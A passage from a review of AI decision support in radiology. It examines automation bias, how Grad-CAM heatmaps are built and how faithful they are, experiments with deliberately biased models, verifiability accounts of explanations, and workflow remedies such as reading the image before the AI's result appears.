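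Stating the AI's accuracy seems an obvious alternative to a vague warning, but experiments with radiologists have mostly kept this information constant. Bernstein and colleagues told all their radiologists that the AI's area under the curve was above 0.85, and Gaube and colleagues described both sources as equal to experts. Neither experiment can show what would happen if radiologists were told a lower figure.

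A trial with other physicians did include a stated accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models.

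Physicians with the additional information scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two components together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light is the more likely cause because it showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, while the overall accuracy figure they saw was the same for good and bad recommendations.

The errors in the study were also easier for the traffic light to flag than those it would encounter in a hospital. The researchers had inserted them on purpose, and three other models would probably detect most of them. When a misleading case causes one model to make an error, other models may make the same error, and the light would then show green for a wrong recommendation.

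### Imaginary AI and real expectations

Psychologists have studied whether a description can change people's expectations of an AI even when there is no AI. These placebo experiments tested lay people on everyday tasks, so they can suggest how priming works but not how radiologists would respond.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles online. Some read that an AI would analyze their webcam image and choose puzzles of a suitable difficulty, although it did neither. In the first of two experiments, this description raised expectations but did not significantly affect error rates. In the second, participants also rated their own performance higher when they believed the AI was adapting to them, but their error rates again did not change significantly.

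Negative messages may not even change beliefs. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told participants in a letter discrimination task that an AI would adapt the interface and either improve or worsen their performance. Again, there was no AI. Participants expected to do well whichever description they read, and a second study confirmed that negative descriptions did not lower expectations.

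If radiologists are similarly optimistic, a short video about the pitfalls of AI may do little to change their minds. But the participants in these tasks had no diagnosis to accept or reject. They also had little reason to think carefully about whether the AI could fail, whereas radiologists know that a mistake could harm a patient. Even without a warning, the radiologists in Gaube's experiment were more sceptical of AI than of a colleague.

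### Why a change in attitude may not change the diagnosis

The videos in the mammography experiment may have failed because they didn't change readers' attitudes, or because they changed attitudes but not decisions. Kloft and colleagues' result supports the first explanation, at least for lay people who hear a negative message. The best evidence from radiologists supports the second, because the radiologists in Gaube's experiment thought less of the AI's advice but didn't clearly follow it less.

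The number of revisions didn't change when the Dutch participants' trust fell, which doesn't show that they ignored their doubts. Ewals and colleagues measured trust after the tutorial and again after the last scan, and participants who lost trust in between had already made many of their decisions before it fell.

A simple model shows why even a perfectly logical reader would rarely change a diagnosis after hearing that an AI is less accurate. Suppose the AI is right with probability *s* on both healthy and diseased patients, and that its errors are independent of the radiologist's own. If the radiologist thinks there is a probability *p* of disease and the AI then reports disease, the odds become

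*p* / (1 − *p*) × *s* / (1 − *s*)

Disease is more likely than not if these odds exceed 1, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − *s*. The radiologist should therefore accept a positive result from an AI that is right 95% of the time whenever *p* is above 5%, and from one that is right 85% of the time whenever *p* is above 15%.

Tripling the AI's stated error rate therefore changes the radiologist's conclusion only if their own estimate lies between 5% and 15% for a positive AI result, or between 85% and 95% for a negative one. Otherwise, the radiologist reaches the same conclusion with more or less confidence. Gaube and colleagues found a similar pattern, with lower ratings but similar diagnoses.

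Real radiologists aren't perfectly logical, and their errors often overlap with the AI's because both look at the same image. Screening also recalls patients at a threshold much lower than 50%, which would move these ranges. A general message would still affect only the cases near the threshold, and it would apply equally to right and wrong advice.

Telling radiologists about a particular weakness can help more than giving them the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on nodules next to a blood vessel. A radiologist is 70% sure that there is such a nodule, but the AI reports nothing. If the radiologist relies on the overall figure, the probability of a nodule drops to about 11%, and the radiologist will probably dismiss the finding. With the figure for nodules near vessels, the probability drops only to about 61%, which gives the radiologist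 reason to keep looking. The radiologist can still trust the AI elsewhere in the lung, where it is more reliable.

The Dutch tutorial showed participants examples of the AI's false alarms and misses, which might have helped them in this way. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with radiologists who received no tutorial, using scans that include cases where the AI makes the kinds of errors the tutorial described.

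## Can an explanation reveal that the AI is wrong?

Telling radiologists about an AI's weaknesses helps only with weaknesses someone has already found. Explanations are supposed to help with the rest. If the heatmap for "pneumonia" highlights a rib, the radiologist can see on that X-ray that something is wrong. For this to work, the heatmap has to reflect the parts of the image the AI used, and the radiologist has to understand what an odd heatmap means. Tests of both conditions have mostly had poor results.

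### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which weights and adds up feature maps from an image-recognition network. These maps are coarse grids of patterns, produced by the network's last layer of filters. Each map keeps the layout of the image, so its top left cell describes the top left of the X-ray.

The network also calculates a score for each category, such as pneumonia. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell, meaning how fast the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients within each feature map to get one weight per map:

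*α*<sub>k</sub> = (1/*Z*) × Σ<sub>ij</sub> ∂*y*/∂*A*<sub>k,ij</sub>

Here *y* is the score, *A*<sub>k,ij</sub> is the value in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and *Z* is the number of cells in a map. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps up cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

*L* = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *α*<sub>k</sub>*A*<sub>k</sub>)

The software then enlarges *L* to the size of the image and lays it over the image in colour.

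Suppose, using invented numbers, that two feature maps have four cells each. The gradients in the first are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. The gradients in the second are −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.3, so its weight is −0.3. Because that weight is negative, the second map's pattern counts against pneumonia.

| Cell | First map | Second map | 0.5 × first − 0.3 × second | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
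| Top left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The finished heatmap is bright in the top left, faint in the bottom left and blank on the right. Real grids are larger but still coarse. Two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had grids of 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, which is wider than many lung nodules. Enlarging the grid to fit the X-ray blurs the edges of the cells and makes the heatmap look more precise than it is.

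### Where, but not why

The 1.5 in the top left came from a pattern with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5. A different pattern with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.75 would have produced the same bright patch. One pattern might be cloudy lung tissue and the other the edge of a chest tube. The radiologist can't tell which one raised the score, because Grad-CAM adds the patterns together before displaying them.

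Blank areas are also ambiguous. The bottom right is blank because the network detected neither pattern there, while the top right is blank because it detected evidence against pneumonia. An ordinary heatmap leaves out such counterevidence, but Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that displays it by reversing the sign of the gradients.

The averaging can even make the location misleading. Suppose the gradients in the first map were 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The weight would still be 0.5 and the top left would still be the brightest cell, although a slight change there would not affect the score. This can happen unless the network averages each feature map before calculating the score, which gives all cells in a map the same gradient.

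Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that their Grad-CAM heatmap showed where a cat was in a photograph but not why the network called it a tiger cat. They therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and drops negative gradients along the way. The combined image showed stripes and pointed ears, which seemed to explain the label.

The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by covering patches of each image and measuring how much the model's score changed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.25 with these changes, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions identically. Older methods reached 0.17 to 0.22, so Grad-CAM was more faithful by this measure, but the agreement was still weak.

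### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that depends on what a network has learned should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. They worked layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the heatmap after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels before training, so that the network could only memorize them.

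Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed in both tests. With random weights, guided backpropagation and the combined method still produced nearly the same pictures as before. These pictures looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines whatever is in an image without any learning. The combined picture may therefore have shown stripes and ears only because the cat had them. Similarly, an outline of the heart and ribs would look anatomically sensible on any chest X-ray, even if the network had learned nothing about disease.

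Researchers haven't settled whether guided backpropagation is faithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested it on images containing two objects, only one of which mattered for the network's task. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed this modified test. Whether a method passes depends partly on the images, so a hospital can't assume that a heatmap method that is faithful in one product will be faithful in another.

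*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) more recently tested a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches and relates them to each other. The test randomized the weights of a model that processed everyday images instead of medical ones. The heatmaps changed a lot, and the paper concludes that they show "what the model sees". The test can't establish that much, because it only detects heatmaps that don't depend on the network's weights. A heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region, like the bright cell with a gradient of zero.

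### Comparing heatmaps with the location of disease

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognize pneumothorax or pneumonia and compared the heatmaps with the diseased regions marked in two public datasets. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a heatmap covers the diseased pixels and few others.

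| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| One fixed map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The fixed map is the average of the diseased regions in earlier images, so it does not depend on the patient's own X-ray. Grad-CAM was no better than this map on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. None of the eight methods did well on both locating disease and the test with random weights. XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, located disease best but failed that test, while Grad-CAM passed it but located disease poorly.

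Guided backpropagation passed the test in Arun and colleagues' study, perhaps because they used a different criterion. A method passed if randomizing the model's weights changed its heatmap more than switching to another patient's X-ray did.

They also trained the same type of network twice. For pneumothorax, the two sets of Grad-CAM heatmaps had a similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical. A software update could therefore change the heatmaps a radiologist is used to, even if the product's accuracy stays the same. The low similarity doesn't prove that either set is unfaithful, because two networks can learn to rely on different evidence.

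For users who want to locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to mark it. Such a network is more accurate, but its marks are advice rather than an explanation, because they show where the disease is supposed to be without showing why.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. It covered ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, and all seven methods located them less accurately than radiologists did, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, one of the seven, the gap was widest on small findings with complex shapes, where a reader might most want help. Its heatmaps were better placed when the network was more confident, so a badly placed heatmap may be a mild warning that the network is unsure. The software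 could give that warning more directly by displaying the network's confidence.

Results from mammography give less reason to expect that a heatmap can warn, even mildly, that the AI is wrong. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, review a test in which the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the radiologist's box around the lesion 41% of the time, both overall and among the cancers that the AI had correctly detected. For two related methods, the figures were 30% and 35% overall, and 31% and 36% for correct detections. If a well-placed heatmap were a sign of correct advice, the figures for correct detections should have been clearly higher. However, if the AI missed very few cancers, the two sets of images were almost the same and the comparison means little.

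Another study in the review tested a network designed to highlight the relevant parts of a lesion. At other hospitals, it still highlighted them even where its accuracy on some tasks fell. Stable explanations are useful, but this stability makes them a poor warning of errors, since radiologists would have seen equally sensible explanations when the AI was performing worse.

### A network that is its own explanation

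Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a more recent network and compared it with MedicalPatchNet, a design that needs no separate explanation. MedicalPatchNet divides a chest X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Colouring the squares by score shows exactly how much each contributed, including those that counted against the diagnosis.

The design was almost as accurate as a standard network of the same type, with an area under the curve of 0.907 compared with 0.908. Its heatmaps pointed to the disease 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM heatmaps of the standard network.

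Even the better heatmap missed the disease more than half the time, but a miss is more informative with MedicalPatchNet. When Grad-CAM highlights healthy tissue, the network may have relied on that tissue, or the heatmap may misrepresent what the network relied on. MedicalPatchNet computes its result entirely from the scores of the squares, so when its heatmap highlights healthy tissue, its strongest evidence did come from there. The heatmap still doesn't show what mattered within a square. MedicalPatchNet also scores each square separately, so it can't compare the left lung with the right, as a radiologist would.

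A heatmap can highlight the right spot without being faithful to what the network used. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly outlines fluid around the lung although the network based its answer on something else. They also cite a network that sometimes used the "L" and "R" markers on X-rays to detect pneumonia. In those cases, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and score poorly against the diseased region. Arun and colleagues make a similar point about chest tubes, which suggest a pneumothorax but lie mostly outside it. Some of the low location scores may therefore come from faithful heatmaps of networks that rely on such cues.

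Developers can report much higher scores. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that its heatmaps pointed to the lesion 91% of the time on 912 CT images. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the heatmaps, but they always read each image without a heatmap first, so a second look could account for some of the gain. Clinicians rated the heatmaps from *HybridCATNet*, a pneumonia detector, 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. Both results show that the heatmaps agree with radiologists, but not that the networks used the highlighted tissue.

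### How often anyone checks

Pesapane and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of explainable AI in mammography. Five only displayed explanations that looked plausible. Seven measured some property of the explanations on the developers' own data, and two tested them on data from elsewhere. None tested whether the explanations helped readers.

That last count makes the field as a whole look worse than it is. The study by Jungmann and colleagues, in which four radiologists classified breast masses with and without heatmaps, seems to meet the review's criteria but is not among the 14. The review's search found only 54 records, so it probably missed other studies too. The review also excluded conference papers, where developers of new methods often publish. The exact numbers are less reliable than the general finding that few developers test their explanations rigorously.

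Medical imaging has the same problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* excluded 90 papers at the last stage of screening because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Its search terms included "physicians" and "questionnaires", so papers without such an evaluation are probably even more common in the wider literature.

Some checks are also very small. In *LungCraft*, two reviewers from the developers' institution judged six heatmaps of lung tumours. The paper calls this check exploratory and says it can't support claims of clinical validity.

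Explanations are also hard to check in mammography because some AI models predict whether a woman will develop cancer years later, and her mammogram may not yet show a lesion to highlight. One study in the review found that such a model's heatmaps focused on small regions when the cancer was up to about a year away, and on general features of the breast when it was more than three years away. A highlighted area far from any lesion could therefore be an error in a detection product but correct in a risk model.

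### An AI that judged pneumonia by age

In a randomized experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped clinicians notice that an AI model was biased. They trained some of the models to be biased in known ways. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

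The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, not radiologists. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Participants judged two cases without AI to establish a baseline, according to Physician's Weekly (2023). They saw AI predictions for six others, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

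| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline, both groups) | about 73% | – |
| Standard AI | about 76% (+2.9 points) | about 77% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased AI | about 62% (−11.3 points) | The heatmap did not undo the loss |

The biased AI roughly halved clinicians' advantage over guessing. Accuracy was the share of correct judgments across the three diseases, so tossing a coin for each disease would have scored about 50%. Clinicians scored 23 points above that without AI and about 12 points above it with the biased AI.

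These clinicians had a good chance to catch the error because the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the bright areas were bone, realize that bone has no bearing on pneumonia, and conclude that the advice was unreliable. Jabbour says a clinician must understand both what the explanation communicates and "the explanation itself".

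A radiologist might do better, since looking at bones and lungs separately is part of the job. But the physicians in Prinster's experiment, most of whom were radiologists, still accepted most of the wrong advice when boxes showed them where to look. Settling the question would require an experiment like Jabbour's with radiologists.

Bias of this kind is also the easiest error for a heatmap to expose, because the misleading evidence lies outside the lungs. If an AI mistakes an old scar for a tumour, a faithful heatmap highlights the scar, where the radiologist would expect it to. If the AI overlooks a tumour, the heatmap may be as blank there as over healthy tissue. The failure in Jabbour's experiment is therefore evidence against heatmaps as a safeguard against AI errors in general, even though it concerned only one type.

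The figures can also be used to estimate how many patients a bias can affect before an otherwise useful AI does more harm than good. Without heatmaps, the 2.9-point gain from a sound AI and the 11.3-point loss from a biased one cancel out if the bias affects about 20% of patients. With heatmaps, the break-even point rises to about 28%, assuming the loss stays the same. The rise comes entirely from a larger gain in cases where the AI was sound, so heatmaps may have been useful in this experiment for a reason unrelated to catching errors.

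### Can a heatmap justify trust in one decision?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021) that current explanation methods cannot justify trust in an individual decision. A heatmap can highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show which feature there affected the AI's output. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the AI used the feature a good doctor would have used, so a sensible-looking heatmap can raise confidence without adding evidence.

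Explanations can also be wrong. A doctor who sees a strange heatmap doesn't know whether the AI or the explanation has failed. The three researchers conclude that doctors should base their trust on thorough testing of the AI in different groups of patients. They think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults.

The mammography review similarly warns that untested explanations can create an "illusion of understanding". It recommends accepting some opacity but requiring both tests agreed in advance and monitoring after installation.

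Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that physicians can use explanations to compare a prediction with medical knowledge and to detect when a model relies on artifacts. Without explanations, they say, a model may be "right for the wrong reason", and physicians can't justify or contest a recommendation they don't understand. These benefits depend on the explanation being good. An unfaithful one would give physicians false grounds for accepting or contesting the advice, and Jabbour's participants did not benefit even when the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant evidence.

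A stronger argument comes from a case where heatmaps exposed a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs from a search engine. The heatmaps showed that it used faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to distinguish them by gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

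This supports using heatmaps to find faults in a model, which Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also endorse. A face is a natural place to look in a photograph of a person, so a single heatmap would hardly have raised suspicion. The researchers could look for patterns across many images, inspect the training data and retrain the network, none of which a radiologist can do while reading one mammogram. Before buying a product, though, a hospital could check whether its heatmaps for several hundred patients often highlight markers, tubes or bones.

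Cynthia Rudin, whose work Wienholt and colleagues cite, agrees that explanations added after training can mislead. She recommends using models that people can understand by design. Results from MedicalPatchNet suggest that this need not reduce accuracy much, at least on chest X-rays. Its heatmap faithfully shows which parts of the image led to the prediction, but not why they did. Nobody has shown that radiologists catch more errors with it.

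Even a thoroughly tested AI that is right 95% of the time is wrong for one patient in 20, and the testing doesn't show which one. People want explanations partly because they need to identify these errors. But current heatmaps don't reliably reveal them, and a radiologist who believes they do may check the image less carefully.

### Explanations that no software produced

Jabbour's heatmaps came from trained models, but people made the explanations in the 2023 mammography experiment, Prinster's experiment and the Dutch CT study. Researchers in other fields do this too. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used a mock-up algorithm that gave only correct advice.

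Hand-made explanations let researchers control quality and choose which errors to study. But an expert who draws a box around a fracture knows where the fracture is, while Grad-CAM's heatmaps pointed to the disease only 37.6% of the time in the test by Wienholt and colleagues. Experiments by Gaube's and Prinster's teams suggested that an expert's arrow raises accuracy by about 4.3 points when the advice is right. Marks as unreliable as these heatmaps would raise it by only about 1.6 points if misplaced marks have no effect, and by less if they distract readers. Commercial products may do better, especially those trained on images with marked lesions.

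When the advice is wrong, hand-made explanations could make the AI look more or less dangerous than it is. An expert who has to illustrate a false diagnosis will probably choose the most suspicious spot on the image, which makes the error harder to notice than a heatmap over a rib would. But real heatmaps can also be persuasive, because networks often make mistakes on ambiguous images. When Selvaraju and colleagues examined their network's errors, they found the heatmaps made the mistakes "seem justifiable".

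Real heatmaps don't solve the problem if the errors are artificial. In the study of six breast radiologists, for example, the altered advice may have conflicted with heatmaps drawn for the AI's original answer.

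## When does an explanation reduce over-reliance, and what works without one?

Heatmaps seldom help clinicians notice that an AI is wrong. Researchers who study people without medical training have proposed that this is because an explanation prevents over-reliance only if it makes the advice easy to check. A radiologist can quickly check a box around a supposed fracture, but has to read the whole image to check whether the AI was right to mark it clear.

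### Accept, check or start again

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice. People who receive advice can accept it, check it or do the task themselves. Accepting takes no effort, but the advice is wrong with probability *q*, and an error causes a loss *L*. Checking takes effort *c*, and doing the task alone takes effort *r*. In a simplified version of this model, where a check catches every error, checking is worthwhile when *c* is smaller than both *qL* and *r*. An explanation helps by reducing *c*, the effort of checking.

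The researchers tested this idea on 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

| Change in the experiment | How often people followed wrong advice |
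|---|---|
| Highlighted path added, small and medium mazes | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added, large mazes | Less often |
| Path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlights | More often than with highlights, about as often as without an explanation |
| Highlight turned blue after crossing a wall | Never, among 15 people |
| 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent | Less often |

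On the large mazes, the highlighted path cut the odds of following wrong advice by a factor of about 5.7 (95% interval 2.4 to 15.8). On the medium mazes, the factor was about 2.5, but the interval (0.7 to 8.0) includes 1, meaning no effect, so it is unclear whether highlights help there. Both figures assume that the published estimates are log-odds, as their size suggests.

The blue highlight eliminated over-reliance, but it requires software that can detect where its own path breaks the rules, and such software could also correct the path. A radiology AI has no comparable rule for testing its diagnosis.

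Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's advice. They sorted 29 tasks from earlier research by whether the explanation allowed this. It did in five tasks, and in all of them people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification, and people with AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three, people with AI did best, but the explanations may have contributed nothing.

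This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published. None of the 29 tasks came from radiology.

They also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. Someone who can trace a path to the exit doesn't need to know whether the AI found it the same way. By this argument, an expert's box around a fracture can help a reader even if no model produced it.

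### A box on a fracture and an image marked clear

If an AI reports a rib fracture and draws a box around it, the radiologist can check a short stretch of bone instead of following 24 ribs, so *c* is much smaller than *r*. This fits the earlier evidence that heatmaps help more with finding a lesion than with judging one.

However, anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall, while a faint line on a rib may be a fracture or an overlapping shadow. Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know enough to recognize a correct one. This may partly explain why most physicians in Prinster's chest X-ray experiment accepted wrong advice despite the boxes, although the software also made accepting it easy.

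A radiologist can use a box drawn on the image to confirm that a fracture is present, but not that the other ribs are intact. Fok and Weld call this "one-sided verifiability". Similarly, if the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may exist.

For an image marked clear, an explanation has nothing to highlight. The AI's claim covers the whole image, so checking it takes the same search as reading without AI, and *c* equals *r*. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example of the danger. During a busy screening session, the AI finds nothing on a mammogram, the radiologist quickly signs it off as negative, and both miss a small mass. In Taib and colleagues' study, UK readers did miss many more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

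These errors are also rare in ordinary screening, so a full search feels unrewarding even though it could save a life. By the earlier rough estimate, the AI would miss a cancer in about one examination in 400. At the 2023 experiment's average of 79 seconds per mammogram, a radiologist would read for almost nine hours to encounter one such cancer.

Software could show the most suspicious region of an image even when its score is below the threshold. This would give the radiologist somewhere to look, and it might help if the AI had detected a cancer but scored it too low. It wouldn't help with cancers the AI hadn't detected, and a low score might reassure the radiologist too much.

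Advice about a BI-RADS category is also hard to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. They predict that highlighting the route to one exit won't help much, but highlighting all three will. Similarly, to help a radiologist choose between categories 3 and 4, an explanation would have to set out the evidence for both.

Heatmaps halved how often six breast radiologists followed wrong categories, which doesn't fit this account easily unless the heatmaps gave the altered advice away.

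### Product reviews, law questions and visual puzzles

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for book reviews, or answer questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that participants couldn't do well just by copying it.

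In the beer review task, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when the words behind the answer were highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence display in any of the three tasks, even when an expert had written them.

On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found its mistakes easy to spot.

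The verifiability account can explain the overall result. An enthusiastic sentence doesn't prove that a review is positive, because the reviewer may end by complaining. To check, people have to read the rest, and judging a whole review took only about 17 seconds anyway. But every group with AI help saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would improve on an answer given without a confidence score.

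According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. They may still have done better than they would have without AI, and the average doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. Another meta-analysis cited in the paper does isolate it, and found that AI assistance improved performance but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further.

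Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them in stages. Their participants were 27 master's students in science and technology fields, not clinicians. For each visual puzzle, the students chose the missing panel, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a short text from a language model. They could revise their choice after each.

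| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. In 206 trials, the student had first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong in these trials, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

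The explanations probably didn't make the puzzles much easier, since the students still had to work out the pattern to know whether the AI was right. Students also saw the explanations only after answering twice, which may have limited the explanations' effect. With 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result when 80 other students answered LSAT questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

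| What students saw | Correct answers | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With reasons from a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With reasons from an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

When students saw the language model's reasons, they followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. The effect on accuracy was large, but the evidence for better error correction is less certain. The paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for both measures, so one is probably a copying error.

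This result also shows a weakness in the verifiability account. Fok and Weld had classified written reasons for LSAT questions as unverifiable, based on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, yet here such reasons helped a great deal. If researchers call an explanation verifiable only after it has worked, no result can prove the account wrong. They could avoid this by first timing how long people take to check an answer with its explanation and how long they take to solve the problem alone. They could then use the account to predict which explanations will reduce over-reliance before running the experiment.

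The LSAT result may not carry over to radiology. Students could check the reasons against the text of the question, whereas a radiologist has to check a description against an image. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasons improved radiologists' accuracy, but radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with them than with a plain answer.

### Remedies that don't depend on an explanation

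Some remedies change when radiologists see the AI's advice or help them decide which advice to check, without making the advice itself easier to check. Training can also help them decide what to check if it teaches them where a product tends to fail.

| Remedy | How it should work | Cost | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the advice appears | Readers search the whole image without knowing the AI's result | A full unaided reading each time | Radiologists |
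| Software that demands an answer first | Readers can't skip the first reading | Less liking and trust | People judging photos of food |
| Showing the AI's certainty | Readers check doubtful advice more carefully | Little extra time | Students, crowd workers and radiologists |
| Separate advice for each data source | A conflict between sources warns readers | More to read | Lay people judging car prices |
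| AI as a later check | Readers finish their work before the AI comments | More time than with AI from the start | Sleep scorers |

Pesapane calls reading the image before seeing the AI's result "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". Reading first hardly protected the six radiologists in his team's experiment, but the wrong advice they received was about categories. It should help more with images the AI marks clear, because the radiologist will have searched the image before seeing a result that might make searching seem unnecessary.

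It is practical for radiologists to read screening examinations before seeing the AI's marks. Conti and colleagues report that radiologists in the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial read each examination without the marks and then with them. The reading workload still fell by almost half because one radiologist instead of two read most of the examinations. All readers in the AI group used this order, so the trial can't show whether the order reduced over-reliance.

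A first answer may protect readers from over-reliance because they feel sure of it, not because it is right. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Confidence helps readers keep wrong answers as well as correct ones.

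Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyze individual AI recommendations and instead develop rules of thumb about when to follow the AI. They wanted to make people think about each case. Their designs included one that withheld the AI's suggestion until participants had given an answer and another that made participants wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced reliance on both wrong and right predictions, and participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

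A hospital could use software that hides the AI's result until the radiologist has entered a finding. But a busy radiologist might enter "normal" without reading the image, just to see the result, and the software would record that entry as a first reading.

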